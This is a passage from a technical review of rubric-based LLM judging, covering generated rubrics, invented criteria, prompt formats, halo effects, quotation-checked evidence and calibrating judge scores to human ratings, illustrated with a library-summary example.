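Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, found that a generated rubric can be worse than none. On 350 difficult pairs, GPT-4o chose the better answer 55.6% of the time without a rubric and 42.9% of the time with one that it had written from the prompt alone. Their remedy, Recursive Rubric Decomposition (RRD), works as follows:

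1. A model reads the prompt and eight sample answers, then drafts criteria.
2. If more than two of the samples satisfy a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones.
3. Filters remove near-duplicates and any criterion that favours a weak model's answers over a strong model's.
4. The cycle stops once the filters have rejected more than a set number of proposals, 15 in the main experiments.
5. A weighting formula reduces the influence of criteria that tend to agree with each other.

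The average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20, and accuracy rose to 73.3%. Rubrics written in one pass with sample answers had already reached 66.8% accuracy, so much of the improvement came from the samples.

The last step has a mathematical justification. In simplified form, the chance of a wrong verdict is at most exp(−R/2), where

R = (w·μ)² / (wᵀΣw)

Here w holds the weights, μ measures how strongly each criterion points to the better answer, and Σ describes how their errors vary together. Suppose there are m equally weighted criteria, each with strength μ and error variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. Then

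R = mμ² / (σ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ])

Ten criteria make R ten times as large as one criterion does if their errors are independent, but only 1.8 times as large if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, R stays below twice its one-criterion value however many criteria are added. Asking in five different ways whether a summary reads well therefore adds little.

RRD's gains haven't carried over to RubricBench. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026; not the Sun and Li of *The Critique of Critique*) reran it with GPT-OSS-120B in *Support Vector Rubrics*, and it scored 57.6%, slightly below the 59.0% the same judge scored with its own rubrics. They explain the gap differently, arguing that models describe what good answers have in common, while a useful criterion tells two close answers apart.

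One system shows a model pairs of answers with a known preference and asks which criteria separate them. It collects about 1,000 criteria in a bank, learns a weight for each, and picks six for each new prompt. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, it scored 82.8% on RubricBench, almost the same as the 83.1% for human rubrics.

This result is impressive, but it is stronger evidence about verdicts than about critiques. When Sun and colleagues kept the chosen criteria and gave them equal weight, accuracy fell to 64.3%. Most of the advantage over self-written rubrics therefore depends on the learned weights, which improve the verdict but don't give the judge better material for its critique. The training data also came from HelpSteer3, one of the collections used to build RubricBench. The team removed examples with overlapping text, but the system may still have learned the preferences of that collection's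 annotators.

The learned and human rubrics also lead to different errors, with verdicts that differ on 26.8% of the pairs. When a user asked for help polishing a self-introduction, for example, the learned rubric favoured a neat list of suggestions, while the human rubric correctly required a revised text. On safety questions, the learned rubrics scored 83.8% and the human rubrics 92.5%.

Rubricon combines several of these ideas. It drafts five rubrics and keeps the one that best separates a strong model's answers from a weak model's. It then looks for gaps, partly by writing bad answers that the rubric might fail to penalize, and removes criteria that are misleading or too easy to satisfy. Across four benchmarks, the correlation between rankings from its rubrics and those from expert rubrics rose from 0.36 for an average first draft to 0.43 after two rounds. This correlation is still modest,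 and Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review the result.

### When the rubric itself is hallucinated

A model can invent criteria when it writes a rubric, just as it can invent flaws when it writes a critique. If a generated rubric requires the library summary to be suitable for children and the original task didn't, the rubric has changed the task before the judge begins its critique.

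To count such problems, Dhole compares a generated rubric with a human reference. A similarity score between 0 and 1 determines which criteria match, using a chosen threshold:

missed = reference criteria without a match / all reference criteria

unmatched = generated criteria without a match / all generated criteria

redundancy = pairs of generated criteria that are too similar / all such pairs

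Suppose the reference for the library summary contains the five completeness questions. A model generates four criteria: the summary gives the opening year, says when the library first opened, gives the lending figure and names the architect. Three reference criteria have no match, so the missed rate is 3/5. One generated criterion has no match, so the unmatched rate is 1/4. The first two generated criteria repeat each other, so one of the six possible pairs is redundant.

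Dhole's term for the unmatched rate, "hallucinations", is too strong. The criterion about the architect is irrelevant, since the notice doesn't name one. But "adds nothing that the notice does not support" would also be unmatched because the reference lacks it, even though it is a good criterion.

RubricBench suggests that this matters in practice. Across five rubric generators, 54% to 76% of the criteria matched nothing in the human rubrics, under a strict definition of a match. In a separate analysis, Claude 4.5 Haiku put only 17.9% of model-written criteria in the lowest category, for irrelevant or invented requirements, compared with 10.1% of human-written criteria. Many of the unmatched criteria are therefore probably reasonable, though the samples may differ and the rater was a model.

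RubricRAG tries to improve generated rubrics through retrieval. For each medical question, it finds similar questions and shows the model the rubrics that physicians wrote for them. With a threshold of 0.2, the results were:

| Measure | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Missed | 56.4% | 41.2% |
| Unmatched | 55.7% | 41.6% |
| Redundant pairs | 12.6% | 17.0% |

Retrieval reduced omissions and unmatched criteria but increased repetition. The direction of these changes is more informative than the levels, because the unmatched rate without retrieval was only 8.7% at a threshold of 0.1.

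Tkachenko and colleagues also showed a model examples of expert rubrics from other tasks in the same dataset, but saw no improvement. Their prompt already contained detailed guidance, so the examples may have added little. The choice of examples may also matter, since rubrics from similar questions helped more than rubrics from random ones in Dhole's tests.

Matching can also miss a serious mistake in the scoring. One of Dhole's examples concerns a woman in labour at a rural health post. The rubric generated without retrieval has five criteria with positive points and five with negative points. The negative criteria should describe bad behaviour, but all five describe good behaviour, such as not downplaying the urgency. An answer that met all ten criteria would gain 17 points and lose 17, for a total of zero.

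### How a bad rubric produces a bad critique

A judge can miss a real flaw if the rubric has no criterion for it. If the library rubric had no item about opening days, a judge could easily overlook "open daily". An irrelevant criterion can lead the judge to criticize something that doesn't matter, such as the missing architect.

In one RubricBench example, a user asked for Java code to convert any SQL database query into a MongoDB one, which isn't realistic. The human-written rubric required the answer to say so. The generated rubric left this out and required specific programming tools that the user hadn't requested. Using the generated rubric, the judge accepted an answer that falsely claimed to handle every case and rejected an honest one as incomplete.

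Objections based on an irrelevant criterion can also be true. In a Rubricon example, a user described a friend with a swollen throat and difficulty breathing after eating peanuts. One answer said that this was anaphylaxis, a life-threatening allergic reaction. A generated criterion penalised certainty about the diagnosis, so this answer scored lower than one that said it "could be anaphylaxis". The first answer ranked higher under the physicians' rubric, which had no such criterion.

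Checking a critique for false statements wouldn't reveal that this criterion was bad. Someone has to check the rubric against the task, preferably before any judge uses it. One practical test is to apply the draft rubric to an output that experts consider good and examine every item the output fails. In the peanut example, Rubricon's pruning step removed the criterion about certainty, and the plainer answer moved back ahead.

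## Prompting for a critique and a score on each dimension

To apply a rubric, a judge needs the original request, the source if there is one, the output, the criterion with its anchors, and some rules for applying the criterion. In the default prompt for *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch tell the judge to ignore the text's overall quality, to be strict about facts but flexible about wording, and not to pick a middle option just because it is unsure. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) include two more rules in the prompt they use in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*. If a criterion says "such as", the output needn't include every example. If a criterion describes a fault, "true" means that the fault is present, not that the output is good.

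*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that, on one set of dialogues, more detailed criteria made scores steadier across differently worded prompts but improved reliability only marginally.

The judge's reply should have a fixed format that a program can read. The *GIM* benchmark, for example, enforces one through the model's interface and retries a failed call up to three times. The program should also calculate the overall score, because judges don't weight the criteria evenly when they give that score themselves. In *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), judges gave an overall preference and a preference on each of five criteria, and the overall results correlated perfectly with the style results.

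### A prompt for the library summary

This prompt covers accuracy. Completeness and clarity would each get their own call, with the same opening and different questions.

```
Check a summary against the notice it summarises.

NOTICE: {notice}
SUMMARY: {summary}

Judge ACCURACY only. Ignore missing details, style and length.
Answer each question "yes" or "no". If the summary leaves a
detail out, answer "no" for that detail.

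a1. Does it give an opening year other than 1962?
a2. Does it give a lending figure other than 40,000 a year?
a3. Does it say or imply that the library opens on Mondays?
a4. Does it give a repair cost other than £120,000?
a5. Does it say the repair ended in a month other than March?
a6. Does it say anything else that the notice does not support?
    Allow reasonable inferences.

The score is 3 if every answer is "no", 2 if one is "yes", and 1 if two or more are "yes". If the notice or the summary is missing or unreadable, the score is "cannot_assess".

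Then write a critique of at most two sentences about the
questions you answered "yes". If there are none, write
"No accuracy errors."

Return JSON with the fields in this order:
answers, score, critique.
```

A correct reply would be:

```
{
  "answers": {"a1": "no", "a2": "no", "a3": "yes",
              "a4": "no", "a5": "no", "a6": "no"},
  "score": 2,
  "critique": "The summary says the library is open daily,
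               but the notice says it closes on Mondays."
}
```

A program can count the "yes" answers and reject a reply whose score doesn't match. It can also flag a critique that contains a complaint about the opening year when the answer to a1 is "no". Neither check would catch a wrong "yes" to a1. To score clarity, the judge would choose an anchor directly.

The limit of two sentences also reduces the number of claims, which a fair comparison with free-form judging would have to allow for.

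### When a criterion does not apply

A question about the repair cost is irrelevant if the notice doesn't mention a repair, so the rubric's author can remove it before the judge runs. If the summary is garbled, the question still applies, but the judge can't answer it.

*Autorubric* has a "cannot assess" verdict for such cases, and the user decides how it affects the score. By default, the program leaves the criterion out of the average, but it can also count the criterion as zero, give partial credit or treat it as a failure. The library summary scored about 0.58 with weights of 3, 2 and 1. If the judge couldn't assess clarity, the score would be 2.5/5, or 0.5, with clarity left out, and 2.5/6, or 0.42, with clarity counted as zero. Leaving criteria out seems fairer, but an output could then get a high score from one or two easy criteria, so the report should also give the number of criteria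 skipped.

Judges rarely abstain when given the option. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), three models judged 5,003 pairs of an output and a criterion, one pair at a time, and each model abstained on between 12 and 29 of them. Technical failures need a separate label. When nine requests to one of the models failed, the software recorded three of them as unmet criteria.

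### Three choices compared

Zhang and colleagues tested several ways of prompting a judge on medical and scientific questions. In their baseline, the judge assessed each rubric item in a separate call, writing an explanation before answering true or false. They changed one of these features at a time. The judges were Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B, both small by current standards.

To measure accuracy, the researchers compared the judges' verdicts with the combined verdicts of three stronger models. Another model decided whether each explanation supported its verdict. Finally, the researchers used the judges' verdicts as rewards to train two small models to answer questions, and compared how well the trained models did.

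| Choice | More accurate verdicts | Explanation supports verdict more often | Better results from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| True/false or 0–10 | Depends on the judge | True/false in 7 of 8 settings | 0–10 in 10 of 16 |
| Explanation first, last or absent | Last in 5 of 8 | Last beats first in 7 of 8 | Last in 12 of 16 |
| Separate calls or all items together | Separate in 7 of 8 | Separate for the smaller judge, mixed for the larger | Separate in 10 of 16 |

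For training, a 0–10 scale, an explanation after the verdict and separate calls worked best. The common practice of putting the explanation first gave the best results in only 3 of the 16 training comparisons. But most of the differences in training results were small.

Zhang and colleagues also used judges without any training. When a judge picked the best of several answers, the gain over a single answer rose from 7.8 points with four candidates to 17.2 with 40. When a judge gave feedback and the model revised its answer once, scores rose in all eight settings, by 1.1 to 22.8 points. This suggests the feedback was useful, although a model did the scoring and the experiment didn't compare different ways of writing the critique.

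Human agreement doesn't come into any of these results, and neither does the truth of the explanations.

### Critique before or after the score

A judge that writes the critique first can draw on it when scoring, but a false critique can then lead to a wrong score. For example, a judge that has just written that a summary gets the opening year wrong will probably mark it down, even if the year is right. Zhang and colleagues suggest this risk as a reason why putting the verdict first helped most in training when the judge was the weaker model.

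There is a little evidence from human labels. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) used a 32-billion-parameter model to score short texts from 0 to 2. The model's scores agreed more with human annotations when the prompt asked for the score before the explanation. Asking for the score first also cut the output from about 150 tokens per judgment to 10, since the researchers needed only the score.

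Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) found evidence on the other side in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* When they removed the explanation, many judges became less consistent, for instance by giving one answer the higher score but preferring the other in a direct comparison. On hard material, consistency worsened by 52% for Qwen3-30B but held steady or improved for DeepSeek-V3. Removing the explanation affects the score much as moving it to the end does, so the two results conflict, and the best order probably depends on the model and the task.

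The order may also matter less for models that reason before they reply, because they may have already weighed the evidence at length before writing the first field. In the *Decision Models* tests, reasoning made up between 58% and 93% of the judges' output tokens.

None of these experiments shows which order produces truer critiques. A critique written after the score could easily be a rationalisation, which would explain why it supports the verdict more often. The library prompt puts the yes/no answers first so that the score is just a count and the critique has specific findings to report. This order doesn't guarantee that the findings are true. A stricter approach makes the judge record quotations before it scores anything.

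### Yes/no or graded answers

A 0–10 scale is useful in training because graded scores produced fewer ties in all eight settings. The training method compares eight answers to the same question and learns from the differences between their scores, so tied answers provide no signal. Fewer ties don't help an editor who wants to know what is wrong with one summary.

Graded scores also looked more stable when Zhang and colleagues repeated the same call, but part of that is arithmetic. They calculated the agreement between two ratings as

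agreement = 1 − |first rating − second rating| / 10

A change from 6 to 7 therefore costs only 0.1, while a change from true to false costs a full point.

The two formats are similarly hard to compare in the *Autorubric* tests. Gemini-3-Flash judged CHARM-100, a set of 100 chatbot conversations, and matched the reference label for factual accuracy, a yes/no criterion, in 87% of cases. On four graded criteria, it matched exactly in 38 to 58% of cases and was within one level in 85 to 93%. More levels make an exact match harder, and a judge that called every answer accurate would have matched 72% of the yes/no labels. The reference labels are also synthetic, so these figures don't directly measure agreement with people.

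For factual details, yes/no questions still seem the better choice because a reader can check each answer against the source.

### One call or one per dimension

If a judge scores every dimension in one call, a strong judgment on one may affect its scores on the others. A judge that penalizes "open daily" on another dimension might also lower the library summary's clarity score, although the sentence is clear. This is the halo effect, which *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) traces to 1920 work by the psychologist Edward Thorndike.

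Correlated scores don't prove that there is a halo, because people who write accurate summaries may also write clear ones. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, therefore used a statistical model to predict each score from the quality of the essay, the severity of the judge and the difficulty of the dimension. The part that the model doesn't explain is the residual:

residual = (actual score − predicted score) / standard deviation

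The halo measure is the average correlation between the residuals for each pair of dimensions. If a judge gives an unexpectedly high score for grammar whenever it gives one for argument, the measure goes up.

In an exploratory test, six cheap models scored practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam on five dimensions. The median halo was 0.31 when the models scored all five dimensions in one call and 0.16 when they scored each in a separate call, with a decrease for five of the six models. This is the most direct evidence here that separate calls reduce the halo effect, though it doesn't show that the scores became more accurate.

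It isn't clear whether LLM judges have a stronger halo than people. Sunkavalli's planned comparison suggested they might, but it used different essays for judges and humans. When both scored the same two sets of essays, the medians for judges were 0.19 and 0.37, while the human raters had values between 0.36 and 0.59. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved, partly because the measure changes a lot with the statistical model. The same human raters had values of only 0.00 to 0.26 when the model included no LLM judges.

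Scoring each dimension in a separate call doesn't consistently improve agreement with people. *Decision Models* (Rao and Callison-Burch) compared separate calls with scoring all dimensions together, using three recent judges and nine datasets with human labels. Only 4 of the 27 comparisons showed a clear difference. Separate calls were better by 5.3 points for GPT-5.6 Luna on answers to general questions, and by 4.5 points for Gemini 3.8 Flash on assistant replies. But on essays by people learning English, scoring all dimensions together was better for the same two models, by 5.9 and 6.1 points.

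The essay result fits poorly with the theory that less halo means better scores. A possible explanation is that both models marked the essays too harshly, and became somewhat less harsh when they scored all the dimensions together. They may not have become any better at telling the dimensions apart. Luna's accuracy on cohesion fell from 44.6% to 32.6%.

Combined scoring appears to hurt weaker judges more. When all items were in one call, Zhang and colleagues' smaller judge marked items "true" more often, especially those in the early and middle parts of the list. The larger judge's answers changed much less.

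Scoring each dimension in a separate call doesn't guarantee that a judge will keep the dimensions apart. In *Multi-Crit*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of answers to questions about images and had people choose the better answer on each criterion. In most cases, different criteria favoured different answers. The models judged one criterion at a time and were told to ignore everything else. Even so, the strongest got every criterion right for only 32.8% of the open-ended questions and 53.2% of the reasoning problems. The measure is strict, because each question had about three criteria and one mistake was enough to fail. A judge that was right 72% of the time on each open-ended criterion would also score about 33% on the open-ended questions if its errors were independent.

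Sometimes a judge needs to see several criteria together. *Autorubric* includes a test on chemistry answers marked by teaching assistants, where one rubric had separate items for a full and a partial explanation. On the partial-explanation item, the judge agreed with the human mark for only 15.6% of 32 answers. Rao and Callison-Burch attribute this to the difficulty of partial credit. Another likely reason is that the judge saw the item by itself and gave credit to full explanations too. Adding "but not a full explanation" to the item might have helped.

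Cost is less of an objection to separate calls than it seems. In the *Decision Models* tests, they took 4.9 times as many requests but cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much:

| Judge | Separate calls (5,003 requests) | All criteria together (1,021 requests) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.84 | $1.01 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $20.59 | $11.52 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $4.18 | $3.40 |

Most of the cost is for output, and a judge must work through every criterion either way. Some providers also charge less when several requests begin with the same text. The prompts in these tests put the criterion before the text being judged, so Luna almost never got the discount on that text. The library prompt puts the notice and summary first, which should save money when the documents are long.

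Separate calls are a sensible default for a small judge or a rubric with only a few dimensions. With a strong judge and a long checklist, one call per dimension, as in the library prompt, is a reasonable compromise.

### With or without a reference answer

A judge can check an answer against a reference answer, but the reference may also encourage it to penalise a good answer that takes a different approach. *Autorubric* doesn't use one by default. The most relevant evidence comes from Sun and colleagues, who had GPT-4 check the claims in critiques and found it less accurate at telling true claims from false ones without the reference answer. This suggests that a reference may help a judge with facts, but it doesn't show that a judge given one writes fewer false claims in its own critiques.

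The judge can already check a summary against its source, and the questions in the library prompt contain the correct details. A reference summary would therefore add little, and the judge might criticize harmless differences from it.

### One judge or several

Asking the same model several times and averaging its scores mostly makes them steadier, but it can't remove an error that the model makes every time. By a standard measure of repeatability, nine of Sunkavalli's 12 judges were dependable with one call, and the other three needed two. Even so, on three of four essay sets, the best judge was further from a trained rater's scores than a second trained rater was.

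Different models may also share errors, so a panel of judges can agree on a wrong score. In the *Decision Models* study, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels on all seven datasets with graded criteria. On the learner essays, average agreement was 0.38 between judges and 0.18 between judges and people, where 1 is perfect.

Each judge needs one call per separately scored dimension, so five judges scoring three dimensions would need 15 calls for one library summary. A program can take a majority vote on the answers to a1, but merging five critiques is harder. Joining them would keep every judge's false claims. Keeping only the faults that most judges reported might remove some invented ones, but it could also lose a real fault that only one judge noticed.

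### Testing the safeguards

*Autorubric* offers several common safeguards, including worked examples with correct verdicts and a random order for the answer options, which should stop a judge from favouring an option because of its position. Rao and Callison-Burch tested them on 80 of the CHARM-100 conversations. The first row below gives each model's accuracy with the default settings, and the others give the change in percentage points:

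| Setting | Gemini-3-Flash | GPT-5.4-nano | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 60.4% | 51.0% | 19.4% |
| Without worked examples | −0.6 | −2.7 | +2.1 |
| Without random order | −0.4 | −4.3 | +4.6 |
| Several calls to the same model | At most +1.1 | −2.0 to −4.1 | +2.1 to +5.4 |
| Without safeguards | −3.1 | −2.7 | −0.2 |

Together, the default safeguards raised accuracy slightly for all three models, but no single safeguard helped every model. The choice of model affected accuracy far more than the settings did. A vote among all three models scored 57.1%, below Gemini alone. Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that the best settings depend on the model and the criterion. But they ran each setting only once, and with 480 decisions per run, each accuracy figure has a standard error of about two points, so many of these differences could be due to chance. Accuracy here is agreement with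 synthetic labels, which doesn't measure whether the explanations were true.

On the chemistry answers, which have human marks, five worked examples raised Gemini-3-Flash's accuracy from 78.0% to 80.7%. They corrected 54 decisions but introduced 32 new errors. In a separate run, five examples raised the cost from $0.51 to $0.92.

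## Tying scores to quoted evidence and to human scales

A program can check that a judge's score follows from its yes/no answers, but the answers may still be wrong. *RULERS* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes the judge support its decisions with quotations, which a program then looks up in the text. The system also fits the scores to human ratings, and it works with any judge model without retraining it.

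### From rubric to score

RULERS has four stages:

1. A language model turns the written rubric into a fixed bundle of traits (dimensions), checklist items, anchors and evidence rules.
2. The judge decides each item as 0 for absent, 1 for partly present or 2 for clearly present, and cites evidence from the text.
3. A program checks the citations and turns the decisions into a score for each trait.
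4. A formula fitted to human ratings turns the trait scores into a final score.

The program gives each bundle a hash, a code that changes if anyone alters a single character, so every output is scored against exactly the same rubric. For ASAP 2.0, a collection of American school essays that people scored from 1 to 6, the bundle has 20 items under four traits: claim, evidence, organisation and language.

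The bundle also sets the kind of evidence each item needs. An item on spelling needs a quotation from one sentence, while an item on the development of an argument needs a passage from a paragraph. For overall flow, the judge writes a short remark and supports it with quotations. If no quotation could settle an item, the system lowers its confidence or asks for human review.

Locking a rubric preserves whichever version the developer happens to keep, which may not be a good one. Hong and colleagues had GPT-4o compile each rubric three times, and the three versions for SummHF, a set of summaries with human ratings, differed a lot. The number of items needing a single-sentence quotation averaged 11.7 out of 20, with a standard deviation of 7.2.

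RULERS locks the rubric rather than the evidence. Its judge returns decisions and quotations in the same reply, so it can decide first and then look for a quotation. Evidence locking requires the judge to find the quotation before it decides, which is the order that Proof-Before-Preference is named after.

### How an error can disappear

The trait score starts from the share of available points that the output earned:

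share = sum of decisions / (2 × number of items)

trait score = 1 + (S − 1) × share, rounded to a whole number

where S is the top of the scale. Suppose that accuracy has three items for the library summary: whether the opening year, the lending figure and the opening days match the notice. The correct decisions are 2, 2 and 0. The share is 4/6, or 0.67, and on a scale of 1 to 5 this gives 3.67, which rounds to 4. The summary gets a good score for accuracy even though it would send people to a closed library on a Monday.

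Adding items makes this worse. With nine correct details and one wrong one, the score is 4.6, which rounds to a perfect 5. The anchors in the earlier library rubric avoid the problem because a single contradiction lowers the score from 3 to 2. Anyone who prefers to average could have the program cap the accuracy score whenever an item gets a 0.

The first version of RULERS did have a cap, but for a different purpose. It kept a trait from getting a high score if too few of the trait's quotations were valid.

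### What a quotation check catches

The program checks whether a quotation appears in the library summary, but not whether it supports the judge's claim. If a judge misreads the summary and quotes it as "opened in 1926", the program will reject the quotation because those words aren't there. But if a judge quotes "opened in 1962" and calls the year wrong, the quotation will pass even if the year is right.

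The paper's own example has the same weakness. In an essay urging people to join a programme called the Seagoing Cowboys, one item is whether the reasons come in a coherent order. The judge quotes the student's sentence about joining "for a few different reasons". The quote is genuine, but it is almost no evidence of how the reasons are ordered. For the item on spelling, the judge quotes "oppurtunity of a lifetime", which is much better evidence.

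The published prompt also requires clear support for a 2 but has no matching rule for a 0. This should discourage unearned praise. To reduce false complaints, however, the stricter rule should apply to a 0, because an invented fault such as "the opening year is wrong" would normally produce that score.

A better rule appears in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, a 2026 study. To refute a claim, a model must copy the words it disputes and quote the text that states an incompatible fact. In the library example, a program could then compare the year in each quotation and reject the complaint.

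Comparing "open daily" with "closes on Mondays" is harder because a program has to detect that they conflict. The fact-checking system uses a second model for this, and its reading must match the first model's. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) also uses a model to decide whether quotations from clinical guidelines support the claims that cite them, with instructions to use no outside knowledge. These checkers can make mistakes too.

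Omissions need a different kind of evidence, because no quotation from the library summary can prove that the month is missing. The judge can quote "ended in March" from the notice, and a program can search the summary for "March". A summary that said "in early spring" would need further checking.

Even checking whether quoted words appear in the text can go wrong. *TenetBench* (Anichkov, Vinogradov and colleagues, 2026) checked the fragments that its judge cited in 1,343 verdicts. Strict matching found only 62.3% of them. Allowing for formatting differences and partial matches raised the figure to 93.7%, which left 85 fragments that were absent. Strict matching would therefore have rejected about 500 fragments, roughly five in six of them wrongly.

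The fact-checking system reduces this problem by standardising quotation marks, dashes and spaces before it compares the texts. It also requires each quotation to have at least two words and eight characters, so "opened in 1962" would pass but "1962" alone would fail.

### Fitting scores to human ratings

The final stage of RULERS deals with judges that use the scale differently from people. First, a regression combines the trait scores with other signals, such as the judge's confidence, into a continuous score z. The system then applies quantile matching:

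g(z) = F_human⁻¹(F_model(z))

F_model(z) is the share of the model's scores at or below z, and F_human⁻¹ gives the human score at the same position in the human distribution. In the 1,000 ASAP 2.0 essays that Rangel and Davalos (2026) sampled for *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, people gave 1% a 6 and 6.2% a 5. An essay that the judge ranks above 95% of the others would therefore get a 5, even if the judge originally gave it a 4.

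Quantile matching spreads out scores that cluster in the middle. Across the 18 open-weight models that Rangel and Davalos tested, 97% of scores were 2, 3 or 4, compared with 85% of human scores. But quantile matching never reverses the order of two outputs, so it can't correct a regression that ranks a bad essay above a good one.

*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) found that its three LLM judges were stricter than a panel of experts. Calibrating their scores on 330 expert scores corrected this, using isotonic regression, which fits a curve that can rise or stay flat but never fall. The calibration also compressed the range, because the scores moved up while the maximum stayed at 5.

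The best way to correct a judge's scores may depend on how many outputs people have scored. In *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a simple linear correction based on 100 examples reproduced the distribution of human scores better than a neural network did, and the two tied on individual errors. With 1,500, the neural network did better on every measure. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) found in *Quantiles, Not Points* that quantile matching reproduced the human distribution best among the methods they compared, and that calibration generally narrows the gap in raw error between small and large judges.

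Researchers have calibrated scores for art critiques as well, but whatever the subject, these methods leave the critique's sentences alone.

### How well RULERS agrees with people

Hong and colleagues tested RULERS with four judge models on four datasets, using 200 human-scored examples from each for calibration. The datasets were ASAP 2.0, SummHF, DREsS (essays by learners of English) and WebNLG (sentences that systems generate from data).

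On ASAP 2.0 with GPT-4o-mini, direct scoring reached a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.458, scoring each trait separately reached 0.557, and RULERS reached 0.708. On this measure of agreement, 1 is perfect and a two-point difference counts four times as much as a one-point difference.

Some of this lead comes from calibration, so the most useful comparison calibrates every method. The table also includes CheckEval, which turns criteria into checklist questions but doesn't verify quotations. All the results are for GPT-4o-mini.

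| Dataset | Direct | Direct, calibrated | CheckEval, calibrated | RULERS | Standard error for RULERS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 | 0.458 | 0.541 | 0.546 | 0.708 | 0.006 |
| DREsS | 0.240 | 0.345 | 0.328 | 0.529 | 0.020 |
| SummHF | 0.328 | 0.366 | 0.389 | 0.398 | 0.031 |
| WebNLG | 0.492 | 0.561 | 0.582 | 0.614 | 0.029 |

RULERS clearly leads on the two essay datasets, but on SummHF and WebNLG it leads calibrated CheckEval by about one standard error or less. Those two sets are closer to the library task, so the evidence that RULERS would help with that task is weak. RULERS also used 3,440 tokens per SummHF summary, more than three times as many as CheckEval.

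The result for SummHF depends on having enough human scores. With 50 calibration examples, RULERS scored 0.281, below the 0.362 for calibrated direct scoring. RULERS also did poorly on SummHF with Llama judges. In the paper's first version, agreement was 0.146 with Llama-3.1-8B, and with Llama-3.1-70B it was 0.395, almost the same as the 0.392 for separate trait scoring.

Calibration can also make results worse. On ASAP 2.0, it lowered the separate-trait method's score from 0.557 to 0.496. For this method, the calibration formula received only the final scores, whereas for RULERS it received the individual trait scores and several other signals.

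### The role of essay length

One of those other signals is essay length. In the Seagoing Cowboys example, the regression uses four trait scores, the logarithm of the essay's length, confidence, uncertainty and a marker for ties. The competing methods didn't receive length as an input.

This matters because people tend to give longer school essays higher scores. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.71 between human scores and word counts on ASAP 2.0. Rangel and Davalos found a rank correlation of 0.73, while the median for their models was only 0.42. They then used 100 human-scored essays to calibrate several predictors:

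| Predictor after calibration | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 0.538 |
| Average of the three best models | 0.621 |
| Essay length alone | 0.688 |
| Three best models plus length | 0.758 |

Essay length alone gives agreement within 0.02 of the RULERS result on the same collection, though the essays and calibration methods differ. Adding length to the three models raised agreement by 0.137, and the gap between calibrated direct scoring and RULERS is only slightly larger, at 0.167. Length could explain much of RULERS's apparent advantage on essays. Testing this would require adding length to the calibrated direct scores too, or removing it from RULERS.

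Rangel and Davalos give an example of how length changes a score. Three models each gave a 610-word essay a 3. In one of their fitted formulas, with m for the average model score and L for the number of words,

s = −6.91 + 0.57 × m + 1.39 × ln(L)

so s is about 3.7. The fitted boundary between 3 and 4 is 3.43, and the essay therefore gets a 4. The human score was 5, so calibration brought the score closer to the human one. But a critique explaining why the essay deserved a 3 would no longer explain its score.

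*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) also includes length in its calibration formula, but for the opposite reason, to correct judges that favour long answers regardless of quality. Whether longer outputs should gain or lose points therefore depends on whether the judge favours length less or more than people do.

Stronger judges may need less correction. On the first 50 essays in Rangel and Davalos's sample, Claude Fable 5.1 reached 0.748 without calibration, about the same as the 0.745 reported for agreement between human raters. The model's interval is wide (0.588 to 0.853), but GPT-4o-mini's results are a poor guide to current models.

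### What each stage contributes

Hong and colleagues also removed parts of RULERS one at a time. These are the results on ASAP 2.0 with GPT-4o-mini:

| Version | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Full system | 0.708 |
| Without evidence | 0.683 |
| Without rubric locking | 0.677 |
| Without distribution alignment | 0.657 |

Each part seems to help a little, but the standard errors are too large to rank them. The paper's first version reported a far larger effect for calibration, with agreement falling from 0.728 to 0.264 when the researchers removed the whole calibration layer. The later test probably removed only the quantile matching and kept the regression.

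For summaries, the benefit of checking evidence is even less certain. In the first version, removing the check lowered agreement on SummHF from 0.337 to 0.328. The standard errors reported later for that dataset are about three times this difference.

Locking may be more useful for consistency. When Hong and colleagues reversed the order of the rubric, agreement fell sharply for direct scoring but hardly changed for RULERS. A developer who compares this month's outputs with last month's needs that stability, even if the average score is no closer to a human's.

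All these results measure agreement with human scores. Hong and colleagues don't count false claims in the judge's explanations, so the drop from 0.708 to 0.683 doesn't show that quotations prevent such claims. The quotation check does guarantee that any quotation it accepts appears in the text.

### LLM-Rubric: combining several dimensions

An earlier system, *LLM-Rubric*, gives better evidence on scoring dimensions separately. Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 nine questions about conversations between users and IT help systems. Eight covered qualities such as conciseness and the suitability of citations, and the ninth asked how satisfied the user would be, from 1 to 4. The model answered each question in a separate call.

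The researchers recorded the probability that the model gave to every possible answer, so they could distinguish a 3 that was near certain from one that was only slightly more likely than the other scores. A small neural network then used all nine sets of probabilities to predict human ratings. Part of the network was specific to each human judge, because one judge may give a 3 where another would give a 4.

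The training data contained 741 ratings of 250 synthetic conversations. On 223 real conversations, the system predicted overall satisfaction as follows:

| Method | Root-mean-square error | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess the average | 0.82 | Not applicable |
| Overall question only | 0.901 | 0.143 |
| Overall question, calibrated | 0.784 | 0.211 |
| All nine questions, calibrated | 0.422 | 0.350 |

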